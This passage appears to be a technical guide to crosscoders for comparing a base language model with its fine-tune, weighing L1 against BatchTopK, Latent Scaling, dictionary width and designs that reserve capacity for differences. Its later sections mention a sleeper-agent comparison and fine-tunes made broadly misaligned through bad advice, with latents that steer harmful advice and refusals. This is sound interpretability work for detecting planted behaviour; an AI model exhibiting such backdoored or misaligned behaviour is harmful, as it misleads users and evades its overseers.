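| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tune-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tune-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
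| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder was unreliable in every case and worst on the narrow fine-tunes, where nearly all the latents it labeled fine-tune-only were false. The zeros for BatchTopK in the last two rows are weak evidence of reliability, because it found no fine-tune-only latents there that could have been false.

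On Gemma, the L1 crosscoder has 1,044 chat-only latents that escape the "false" label, and the BatchTopK crosscoder has only 133. Stricter limits on the ratios show that this higher count does not mean L1 finds more real differences along with more noise. The next table gives the number of latents for which both ratios fall below each limit, with L1 first and BatchTopK second.

| Fine-tuned model | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
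|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 13, 301 | 201, 979 | 982, 2,035 | 2,970, 3,269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 234, 382 | 765, 1,263 | 1,594, 2,073 | 2,440, 2,848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 24, 137 | 236, 517 | 790, 1,109 | 1,330, 1,990 |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 7, 13 | 21, 55 | 35, 158 | 204, 529 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 22 | 24, 127 |

BatchTopK has more latents than L1 below every limit, apart from one tie at zero. Minder and colleagues say they compared equal numbers of candidates, for example the 3,176 chat-only latents from L1 and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. But several BatchTopK counts in the published table are above 3,176, such as 3,269, so the table must draw on a bigger pool. They report that with matched pools on Gemma, BatchTopK still had more latents below every limit.

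The BatchTopK counts also show that the usual cut-off of 0.9 on the relative decoder norm is strict. On Gemma, 301 latents have both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 are above the cut-off. On the medical fine-tune, 13 latents have both ratios below 0.2, and none are above the cut-off. If the fine-tune-only band is empty, it is therefore worth running Latent Scaling on the highest-ranked latents before concluding that fine-tuning added nothing.

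BatchTopK's advantage over L1 is smallest on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. At the 0.2 limit, it has 1.6 times as many latents as L1 on Llama, compared with 23 times as many on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK's own false rate is also highest on Llama. Llama is only one model, and its ratios come from 10 million tokens, compared with 50 million for the Gemma L1 latents. Even so, a BatchTopK crosscoder on a much larger model may need checking.

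Minder and colleagues found similar problems with L1 when they applied Latent Scaling to an independently trained crosscoder, the Gemma crosscoder by Kissane and others. For 17.7% of its 265 chat-only latents, the reconstruction ratio fell within the middle 95% of values for shared latents. The error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, so complete shrinkage seems to have been the bigger problem.

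BatchTopK also reconstructs the activations better at a similar L0.

| Base and chat model | L1: FVE | L1: L0 | BatchTopK: FVE | BatchTopK: k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.6% base, 84.9% chat | about 100 | 88.1% base, 87.0% chat | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.5% | 110 | 81.5% | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | 201 | 81.5% | 200 |

One possible reason, as in the shrinkage example, is that the L1 penalty shrinks every active latent below its best-fit value. This includes shared latents and the chat side of chat-only latents.

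BatchTopK also changes the base-only and shared latents. The Gemma L1 crosscoder has 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder has 5. Under L1, 90% of shared latents have base and chat decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% under BatchTopK. Some of what fine-tuning changed may therefore appear as a difference in direction between a shared latent's two decoder vectors, which a list of chat-only latents leaves out.

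### What L1 still does well

An L1 crosscoder contains useful latents, but the relative decoder norm is a poor way to find them. Minder and colleagues used Latent Scaling to find three L1 latents that respond to requests beyond the model's knowledge, questions about Gemma itself and requests that need reinterpreting. These rank 2,598th, 2,686th and 3,143rd by relative decoder norm among the 3,176 chat-only latents. A reviewer working down this ranking would check more than 2,500 latents, most of them not truly chat-only, before reaching the first of the three.

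Ranking by Latent Scaling largely solves this problem. The L1 latents with low ratios are about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents, and the best L1 latents nearly match BatchTopK's in a test that patches latents into the base model's activations. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore run Latent Scaling on it instead of training a new one.

The faults also matter less if the analysis does not depend on decoder lengths. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used the summed L1 penalty to compare checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models during pre-training. It assigned each latent to a checkpoint based on how much the latent helped each checkpoint complete sentences grammatically. A concept that L1 had split could still mislead this analysis, but a short decoder vector alone would not determine which checkpoint a latent was assigned to.

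L1 needs no fixed $k$, which helps if nobody knows how many concepts are typically present on a token. The number of active latents depends on how much error each one removes. But most researchers want a particular L0, and with L1 they have to search for the coefficient that produces it. Minder and colleagues used coefficients of about 0.04 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.036 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.021 for Llama 3.1 8B, and raised the Gemma coefficient slightly for the second pass through the data to lower L0. With BatchTopK they could set $k$ directly, although on the 8B model they had to start with a high $k$ and lower it gradually to prevent dead latents.

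L1 may also give dictionaries that are more reproducible across seeds. In Delisle and Tan's SAE experiments on Gemma 2 2B, 97% of the 50 most important latents had a close match in a run with another seed when trained with L1, compared with 72.5% with BatchTopK. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction dominates the activations, the shares were 97% with L1 and 33% with BatchTopK. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share with a close match from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

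The same combination would be natural to try in a crosscoder, though it seems to be untested on a base model and its fine-tune. A small penalty on the joined length should be safer than one on the summed lengths, because it preserves the ratio between the two decoder vectors and penalizes a shared latent less than a split pair.

### Variants of BatchTopK and other activation functions

Minder and colleagues tried scoring latents in BatchTopK by the norm of their concatenated decoder vectors instead of the sum of the two vectors' norms. With the sum, a shared latent with two decoder vectors of norm 1 scores twice as high as an exclusive latent with one such vector and the same activation. With the concatenated norm, it scores only 1.41 times as high, so exclusive latents should be somewhat more likely to be selected. The change did not produce more chat-specific latents.

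They also tried selecting latents separately for each model, which removes the advantage shared latents have in being selected. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them showed latent decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents again did not rise. Both results favor the standard version with summed lengths, at least for Gemma 2 2B.

JumpReLU is another option, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero. BatchTopK works similarly at inference, but uses one threshold for the scores of all latents. There seems to be no published test of JumpReLU in a two-model crosscoder, so the nearest evidence comes from related dictionaries.

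*Cross-Layer TopK* got discouraging results with JumpReLU in transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. The penalty on the number of active latents faded as that number neared the target, so training stalled at an average of 452 active latents per token. The JumpReLU transcoder left 32.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1% for the best TopK version, and 41.2% of its latents were dead, compared with about 3%. Lowering the number of active latents too quickly left many latents dead, so finding a good coefficient took repeated runs. A better penalty might avoid some of these problems, but anyone trying JumpReLU should allow time for tuning.

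Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a tanh penalty as a further alternative to plain L1, without reporting a comparison.

Most crosscoders from 2026 use some form of TopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK with $k = 200$, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* used a shared TopK budget of 400. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small standard model with a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. The two models were trained separately. The best crosscoder combined BatchTopK with latents that the two models had to share, and had an FVE of about 87%.

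Kassem and colleagues argue that after narrow fine-tuning, shared latents take up nearly all of BatchTopK's budget of active latents, so the few latents that matter are rarely selected.

### Judging a crosscoder that somebody else trained

The histogram of relative decoder norms can be misleading. Three well-separated peaks look like a clean result, but Minder and colleagues conclude that in an L1 crosscoder they are largely a product of the loss. A BatchTopK histogram with a thin tail of chat-only latents may look less striking and still be more accurate. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm and the two Latent Scaling ratios were strongly correlated, at 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. (These are presumably magnitudes, since a good chat-only latent has a high norm score and low ratios.)

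Finding thousands of chat-only latents with an L1 crosscoder is not evidence that fine-tuning changed the model much. The latents that fire most often are especially suspect, because in the Gemma L1 crosscoder, a latent's activation frequency had a rank correlation of 0.83 with its error ratio. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship. A count of chat-only latents from an L1 crosscoder is worth reporting only alongside the number that pass Latent Scaling.

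For a new run, BatchTopK with summed decoder norms is the better default. Latent Scaling is worth applying to the few thousand latents with the highest relative decoder norms, including those below 0.9, because on Gemma more than half of the latents with very low Latent Scaling ratios were below 0.9.

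## Dictionary width and the number of active latents

The width of a crosscoder limits how many concepts it can represent in total, while k limits how many it can represent on an average token. When either limit is tight, the crosscoder is most likely to leave out concepts that only one model has. A shared latent takes up one dictionary entry but reduces the reconstruction error for both models, so training tends to favor it over a latent that reduces the error for only one.

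### Why the two settings go together

If latent $j$ is active on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens, these fractions add up to L0. In a dictionary of $D$ latents, the average firing rate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_j p_j = \frac{L_0}{D}$$

With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent is active on one token in 737. Doubling the width at the same k halves that rate. The latents can then represent narrower concepts, but each is trained on half as many tokens, and more of them may die. Doubling k at the same width doubles the rate and raises the fraction of variance explained (FVE). However, the additional activations are the weaker ones that the smaller k excluded, and a latent with many weak activations is harder to interpret.

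A wide dictionary with a very small k may have a latent for a rare chat concept but seldom activate it, because other latents activate more strongly and are kept instead. A narrow dictionary with a large k can reach a good FVE by adding up many general latents, none of which represents the rare concept by itself.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Expansion factor | L0 or k | Average firing rate | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
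| Gemma 2 2B, replication (L1) | 16,384 | 7 | 81 | 1 in 202 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues (BatchTopK) | 73,728 | 32 | 100 | 1 in 737 | 87–88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken | 131,072 | 32 | 200 | 1 in 655 | 82% |
| Smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | about 250,000 | not public | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1 million | not public | – | – | – |

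A crosscoder reconstructs two activation vectors, so an expansion factor of 32 gives it only 16 latents for each activation value it reconstructs. Someone used to choosing widths for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may therefore want a wider dictionary.

Many of the values in this table are conventional. The replication used default settings based on experience with SAEs, and its developers did not tune them systematically. Minder and colleagues matched their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders at an L0 of about 100 to make the comparison fair, so their choice is not evidence that 100 is the best value. For Llama 3.1 8B they used a k of 200, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for models of similar size. A k of 100 for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and 200 for models of about 8 billion is a reasonable starting point, but two sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

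### How shared latents crowd out exclusive ones

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the competition in terms of the L1 loss. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, because the penalty adds the lengths of its two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the error in two models. If a latent reduces the loss by more than its penalty adds, doubling both doubles the net gain.

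The shrinkage example from the previous section shows this in numbers. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to a model's activation on a fraction $q$ of tokens. The best L1 latent contributes a vector of length $a - \lambda/2$, and the average loss falls by

$$q\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \ \text{if one model has the concept}, \qquad 2q\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \ \text{if both have it equally}$$

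With $a = 5$ and $\lambda = 4$, the saving is 9 per active token for an exclusive latent and 18 for a shared one. If the dictionary has too few entries to cover every concept, training should favor the concepts that save the most. An exclusive concept then has to occur twice as often as an equally strong shared one to get an entry.

BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty, but shared and exclusive latents still compete to be active. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive latent reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. Training favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the exclusive latent, even though the exclusive latent reduces the loss more in the one model it describes.

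When a token has room for only one more active latent, BatchTopK tends to keep a shared latent over a model-specific one, and a larger k would make room for both. Over the whole of training, the two also compete for a dictionary entry. How much an entry reduces reconstruction error over training depends also on how often its concept occurs, and a larger k doesn't help a concept that has no entry.

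An exclusive concept that doesn't get its own latent may still be partly captured by a latent that covers two such concepts. Suppose a latent must save at least 1.1 per 10,000 tokens to stay in the dictionary, and every concept occurs on one token in 10,000. The shared concept above saves 1.2 and gets a latent, while the exclusive one saves 1.0 and does not. If the chat model has two such exclusive concepts, which never occur together and whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a latent pointing halfway between them captures a share $(1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65$ of each concept's squared length. It saves 0.65 on each, for a total of 1.3, which is above the 1.1 threshold.

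The merged latent fires twice as often as a latent for either concept would, and its strongest examples cover two different subjects. Merging more concepts strengthens the effect. With ten concepts and a cosine similarity of only 0.1 between each pair, the merged latent would save 1.9 and fire ten times as often. Interpretability researchers call a latent with several unrelated meanings polysemantic.

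Based on their test of selecting latents separately for each model, Minder and colleagues suggest that the preference for shared latents also helps keep false chat-only latents out of the dictionary.

### Toy models with a known number of concepts

Nobody knows how many concepts a real language model represents, so researchers have tested the argument on synthetic activations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues created activations for two imaginary models by adding up known factors, some shared by both models and some exclusive to one, and trained crosscoders on these activations.

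| | Ample dictionary | Tight dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factors | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive factors per model | 75 | 100 |
| True factors in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the crosscoder | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per true factor | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Do exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones? | no | yes |

The competition argument predicts this result, but it is surprising that the effect appears even though the tight dictionary had more latents than factors, so every factor could have had its own. Competition apparently starts before there are fewer latents than factors, perhaps because training uses several latents for some factors or leaves some latents unused. A practitioner should therefore use many more latents than the concepts they expect to find. The two set-ups also differ in their number of factors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of width.

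Jiralerspong and Bricken vary only the dictionary size in a larger toy model. It has 2,048 concepts in a space of 256 dimensions, with 51 concepts exclusive to each of the two models being compared. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million synthetic activation pairs and counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Averaged over five seeds, an ordinary crosscoder recovered fewer of the exclusive concepts than a design that reserves part of the dictionary for them. The difference was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which they consider the most realistic case.

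All the designs tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. If training stops early, the crosscoder will therefore have too few exclusive latents for reasons unrelated to its width, even though its FVE may already look good.

Toy models also show a limit to what a wider dictionary can fix. In their comparisons of real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. In their toy model, however, when they varied the true numbers of exclusive factors, the exclusive latents followed the true proportions. They could reproduce the near-equal numbers only by making every factor available to both models, with some factors rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder represented these factors as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. A wider dictionary would not remove such latents, because they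 reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept.

### Exclusive latents in real models

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful and found that exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones. Many appeared polysemantic, firing in seemingly unrelated contexts. Shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions were often more specific and tended to respond to a single token. When the exclusive latents are hard to interpret, these shared latents may reveal clearer differences between the models.

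Limited width probably explains only part of the tenfold gap. The doubled saving alone should produce a roughly twofold gap, so the rest would have to come from merged concepts or something else. The L1 penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used may contribute, since the false chat-only latents it produces tend to fire often.

BatchTopK removes most of those false latents, but Minder and colleagues still found that model-specific latents often fired more than shared ones in their BatchTopK crosscoder. This supports the competition argument, though the chat template may also contribute. Many of that crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, which occur in every conversation, so even a latent for a single clear concept could fire often.

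The strongest evidence for competition is that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues brought the two firing rates close together by giving common concepts that both models share their own latents with a lower sparsity penalty. The next section describes this change.

A high firing rate is therefore a reason to inspect a chat-only latent more closely, but not to discard it. It helps to look at examples from across its full range of activation strengths, because a merged latent's second meaning may appear only at lower strengths. Firing rates are comparable only within one crosscoder. The average in the replication is more than three times that in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder only because L0 and width differ.

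### What nobody has measured well

Minder and colleagues say they cannot tell how width and sparsity would affect their findings in larger models or at other layers. Their comparison with the narrower replication crosscoder does not help much, because too many other settings differ.

The most encouraging result for narrow dictionaries is that Kassem and colleagues recovered much the same behaviors with an expansion factor of 5 as with 32. But they studied narrowly fine-tuned models, using a crosscoder variant designed to favor differences between models. An ordinary crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version may need more width, because it has many more differences to represent and isn't designed to favor them.

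Some evidence suggests that a crosscoder with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 100 misses a good deal. In Minder and colleagues' patching test, the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the chat model's activations closed slightly more of the gap to the chat model's own predictions over full responses than the reconstruction did. On the first few response tokens, the reconstruction did far better.

This shows that the dictionary is incomplete, but a wider one might not capture the rest. The missing part could be rare concepts that need more entries, weak concepts that need a larger k, or structure that no sparse dictionary represents well.

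### A selection rule from 2026

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* accepts a combination of expansion factor and k if the FVE is above 0.75 and L0 is at most 250 for both the base model and the fine-tune. All 18 crosscoders in the study use an expansion factor of 8 and a TopK budget of 400.

The rule sensibly checks each model separately and sets a limit on L0 as well as a target for the FVE. All 18 runs met the L0 limit, with between 199 and 225 active latents per model. Four of the six Llama runs missed the FVE target in one of the two models. Two missed it narrowly, at just under 0.75, and the two late-layer runs missed it by more. The study analyzed all four anyway, treating the rule more as a guideline than as a strict requirement.

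A more serious problem is that the rule ignores dead latents, which made up 94% to 97% of every dictionary. For Llama-3.2-3B, an expansion factor of 8 gives 24,576 latents, but only about 800 to 1,200 of them were alive, fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of the model's activations. The other two model families also had fewer live latents than activation dimensions. Roughly a sixth to nearly a third of the live latents were active on each sample, so these dictionaries were neither wide nor sparse in practice. Anyone applying the rule should calculate the expansion factor from live latents only.

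A crosscoder with a higher FVE also does not necessarily capture differences better. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Gemma, and the one trained with BatchTopK had a higher FVE than the one trained with L1. Yet when they swapped in all the latents, both closed nearly the same share of the gap in predictions, 59% over full responses and 78% on the first few tokens. A minimum FVE is useful for rejecting failed runs, but the choice among the remaining runs should depend on what each crosscoder finds.

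### A small sweep

For a new pair of models, six runs are enough to show whether width or k is holding the crosscoder back. For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, reasonable settings are:

| | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,432 latents (expansion 8) | | run | |
| 36,864 latents (expansion 16) | run | run | run |
| 73,728 latents (expansion 32) | | run | run |

The middle column shows the effect of width and the middle row the effect of k. The bottom right run tests whether a wide dictionary benefits from a larger k when a narrower one does not. For an 8-billion-parameter model, doubling each k would match published practice. On most hardware, memory limits how wide the dictionary can be.

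All the runs should use BatchTopK and the same text in the same order. Because exclusive latents form late, it helps to score each run three quarters of the way through training as well as at the end. If the score is still rising quickly, the run is too short to be much use for judging width.

The score should be the number of latents that pass Latent Scaling's limits on the reconstruction and error ratios, not the raw count of chat-only latents. Testing every latent with a relative decoder norm above 0.6 avoids choosing a different number of candidates for each width. All runs should use the same held-out tokens for these tests.

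Both ratios depend on how well the rest of the dictionary reconstructs the activations, which changes with width and k. The plain ratio $\nu_j$ is fitted to the models' original activations, so its target is the same in every run. If the two kinds of ratio rank the settings differently, the latents causing the disagreement need closer inspection.

A wide dictionary can also raise its score by splitting one concept into several latents. Grouping the passing latents whose chat decoder vectors have cosine similarity above 0.9 gives a rough count of distinct concepts. Some splits are informative, so the groups are worth reading before discarding them. For example, Minder and colleagues' crosscoder has separate latents for harmful instructions and for stereotypes, and steering with them produces different kinds of refusal.

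Finally, the middle setting needs a second run with another random seed, to show how much of any difference is training noise.

| Result | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct passing latents keep increasing up to the widest run | too few dictionary entries | a wider dictionary, or reserved capacity |
| Exclusive latents fire much more often than shared ones, but less so as width grows | competition for entries | a wider dictionary, or reserved capacity |
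| A larger k raises the FVE but not the number of passing latents | the extra activations mostly go to shared concepts | the smaller k |
| Chat-only latents increase but passing latents do not | more false chat-only latents | the narrower dictionary |
| Width increases but the number of live latents does not | dead latents | a fix for dead latents before any more width |

If several settings score about the same, the one with the narrowest dictionary and the smallest k is best, because it has the fewest latents to read and the fewest active on each token.

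## Reserving dictionary capacity for differences

A wider dictionary leaves more room for latents exclusive to one model but needs more memory. Several researchers have instead changed the loss or the dictionary's layout so that more of its capacity goes to differences between the two models.

| Design | What changes | Settings | Tests on a model and its fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated shared latents | some latents have one decoder vector for both models and a low sparsity penalty | 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty | two pairs of Claude-like models, ten narrow fine-tunes |
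| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | fixed groups of latents serve only one model | 5% for each model, 90% shared | preliminary trials only |
| Delta-Crosscoder | an extra loss on the difference between the two activations | 20% shared, 80% free | ten narrow fine-tunes |
| Tied crosscoder | a concept can be active in either model alone or in both | 16,384 groups of three latents | Gemma 2 2B |
| Separate BatchTopK selection | each model has its own budget of active latents | same k for each model | Gemma 2 2B |

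### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made common concepts cheap to represent. They divided the dictionary into a small set $S$ of latents that the models must share and a large set $F$ of ordinary ones, and trained with the loss

$$L = \sum_m \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j \|d_j\| + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

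where $m$ runs over the two models. A latent in $S$ has a single decoder vector $d_j$, which serves both models, and $\lambda_S$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The discount is larger than this ratio suggests, because the penalty counts the length of a tied vector once but counts two lengths for an ordinary shared latent. At equal strength, a tied latent incurs only 5% to 10% of the usual penalty.

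The tied latents can fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves the exclusive latents with less competition. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose to tie about 4% of the dictionary because the exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared ones. The same criterion can guide the choice of how much to tie in a new run.

With this loss, most exclusive latents had one clear meaning in both comparisons, and about 90% of those in the sleeper-agent comparison related to the planted behavior. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for and gave no comparable percentage for the ordinary loss on the same pair, so it is unclear how much the tied latents contributed. The change made exclusive latents easier to interpret, but it does not explain why they were still split about evenly between the two models.

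The main drawback is that a tied latent cannot show that fine-tuning rotated or strengthened a concept. If a concept has the vector $u$ in the base model and $v$ in the chat model, the best single vector for both is the midpoint $(u+v)/2$, which leaves $(u-v)/2$ unexplained in the base model and $(v-u)/2$ in the chat model. A free latent representing this remainder would have two decoder vectors of equal length and opposite directions. Its relative decoder norm would be 0.5, so it would count as shared even though it represents a change.

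Chaudhari and colleagues found some latents like this when they compared their two separately trained models. Among the free latents with decoder vectors of similar length, some pairs had a cosine similarity close to −1. They did not investigate the cause, but when the dictionary has tied latents, such latents are worth reading alongside the exclusive ones. Tied latents also make it more important to scale each model's activations separately, because a difference in overall length would leave a small remainder for every tied latent.

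The penalty ratio may need tuning. In Chaudhari and colleagues' comparison, a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave a high L0 and poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect they needed a higher ratio because their models had less in common than a base model and its fine-tuned version.

BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce for the tied latents, so Jiralerspong and Bricken raised the number of them that could be active. They tied 10% of the dictionary and tried multiplying that number by 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 on synthetic data, where doubling it recovered the most concepts. This is a reasonable starting point for a BatchTopK run. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses a forced-shared group of 6%, but so few latents survived in those runs that the results don't help much in choosing a size.

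### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken went further and assigned latents to models before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has a group $B$ for one model, a group $C$ for the other and a shared group $S$. For a base model and a chat model, and leaving out the constant offsets, the reconstructions would be

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_{j \in C \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

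The loss is the usual sum of squared errors, plus a term that revives dead latents. A latent in $C$ has no base decoder vector and gets no gradient from the base model's error, so training cannot turn it into a shared latent. Its encoder also takes only the chat model's activations as input. In the main runs, each exclusive group had 6,554 of the 131,072 latents, and the other 117,964 were shared.

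On the synthetic data described in the previous section, this design also recovered more exclusive concepts than designated shared latents did, and it learned them earlier in training. However, it usually had a higher rate of false positives. Some latents in the exclusive groups represented shared concepts, and others matched no true concept. Those that matched no true concept should be easier to filter out, because they are likely to do badly on interpretability tests.

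The tests on real models compared different architectures, not a base model with its fine-tune. One pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the other was GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For the first pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether a latent's effect would carry over to the other model:

1. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
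2. They steered the first model with the latent's decoder vector and the second with the mapped vector.
3. A language model rated how similar the two effects were, and a low similarity gave a high exclusivity score, up to 5.

The dedicated latents' scores clustered near 5, while the scores of the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive latents had two peaks, with many more at 1. Those latents were not very exclusive. The 500 that leaned most toward Llama averaged only 0.89 in relative decoder norm, measured as a simple share, and the 500 that leaned most toward Qwen averaged 0.83 on Qwen's side.

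The dedicated groups also contained more latents with a recognizable effect on behavior. They included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for Chinese government positions in Qwen, while the ordinary crosscoder had only a broad version of the Chinese government latents. Reserving capacity did not harm the usual training metrics, as both crosscoders had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.817 and about 5% dead latents.

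Group size affected how much detail the crosscoder found. With 1% or 3% of the dictionary reserved for each model, it still found the main political latents but missed some narrower ones. Most latents in the exclusive groups did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for initial screening, followed by steering and other tests.

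Preliminary trials of reserved latents on a base model and its fine-tune were discouraging because they produced "mirror features", exclusive latents for the two models that closely resemble each other. One reason may be that the reserved groups were too large. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, reserving 5% for each model sets aside 3,686 latents per model. At that width, the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma had only 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones, and even Latent Scaling found only about 300 strong candidates. Most of the reserved latents would therefore have no exclusive concept to represent. They could die, or a shared concept could fill one latent in each group.

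Much smaller groups would suit a fine-tune better. At that width, reserving 0.5% to 1% of the dictionary for the chat model would give it 369 to 737 latents, and the base model probably needs fewer. These sizes are estimated from the Gemma counts, and nobody seems to have tested them.

The relative decoder norm can't be used to judge a latent from an exclusive group, because the norm is always exactly 0 or 1 there. Latent Scaling still works and is essential here, because a latent in the chat group cannot detect whether the base model has the same concept on the same token.

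### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes, whose effects are often too small to earn a latent in an ordinary crosscoder. It adds a loss on the difference between the two activations, $\Delta = x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}$, where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model:

$$L_\Delta = \left\|\Delta - \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

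The sum covers only the free latents $F$, so the shared latents cannot account for the difference. The full loss is the reconstruction loss plus a sparsity term plus $0.005 L_\Delta$.

The weight of 0.005 depends on how the code scales the losses. Let $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{ft}}$ be the two reconstruction errors. If the shared latents have the same decoder vector in both models, $L_\Delta$ is just $\|\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2$, and the ordinary loss already includes half of it:

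$$\|\varepsilon^{\text{ft}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2$$

Kassem and colleagues found that delta loss weights above 0.005 dominated training and harmed reconstruction. This is surprising because adding 0.005 would raise the weight on the difference only from 0.500 to 0.505, which should hardly matter. One explanation is that their code averages the reconstruction error over the thousands of numbers in an activation but sums the delta loss. Anyone reimplementing the method should print the size of both terms and tune the weight instead of copying 0.005.

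The other settings also favor differences. Only 20% of the dictionary is shared, compared with 90% in a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, but the shared group is allowed more active latents. Kassem and colleagues list a k of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for the shared group. Smaller shared groups left more latents dead. The training text also includes the two models' own replies.

They tested the design on ten fine-tunes of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

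- Two models learned a false fact, about either a Kansas abortion vote or cake baking.
- One played a game in which it hinted at the word "gold" without saying it.
- One acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.
- Six became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, with a Llama and a Qwen version of each.

For each model, they took the three free latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered with each one, and read the texts that activated it most. They counted a design as successful if at least one latent passed.

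| Design | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 |

The third row is uncertain because Kassem and colleagues list five successful models in one place and count four in another.

Some successes were clearer than others. For the false facts, steering one latent made the model bring up their topic in reply to unrelated questions. In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Steering never made the word-game model say "gold", though that word appeared in the texts that most strongly activated one of its latents. For the cat preference, steering had weak effects unless the prompt asked about favorite animals.

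Many of these vectors also worked in the original model. For example, adding the misalignment vector to it produced misaligned answers. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing direction more active instead of creating a new one. Because such latents work in both models, they would count as shared under Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score, which makes the score a poor fit for fine-tunes.

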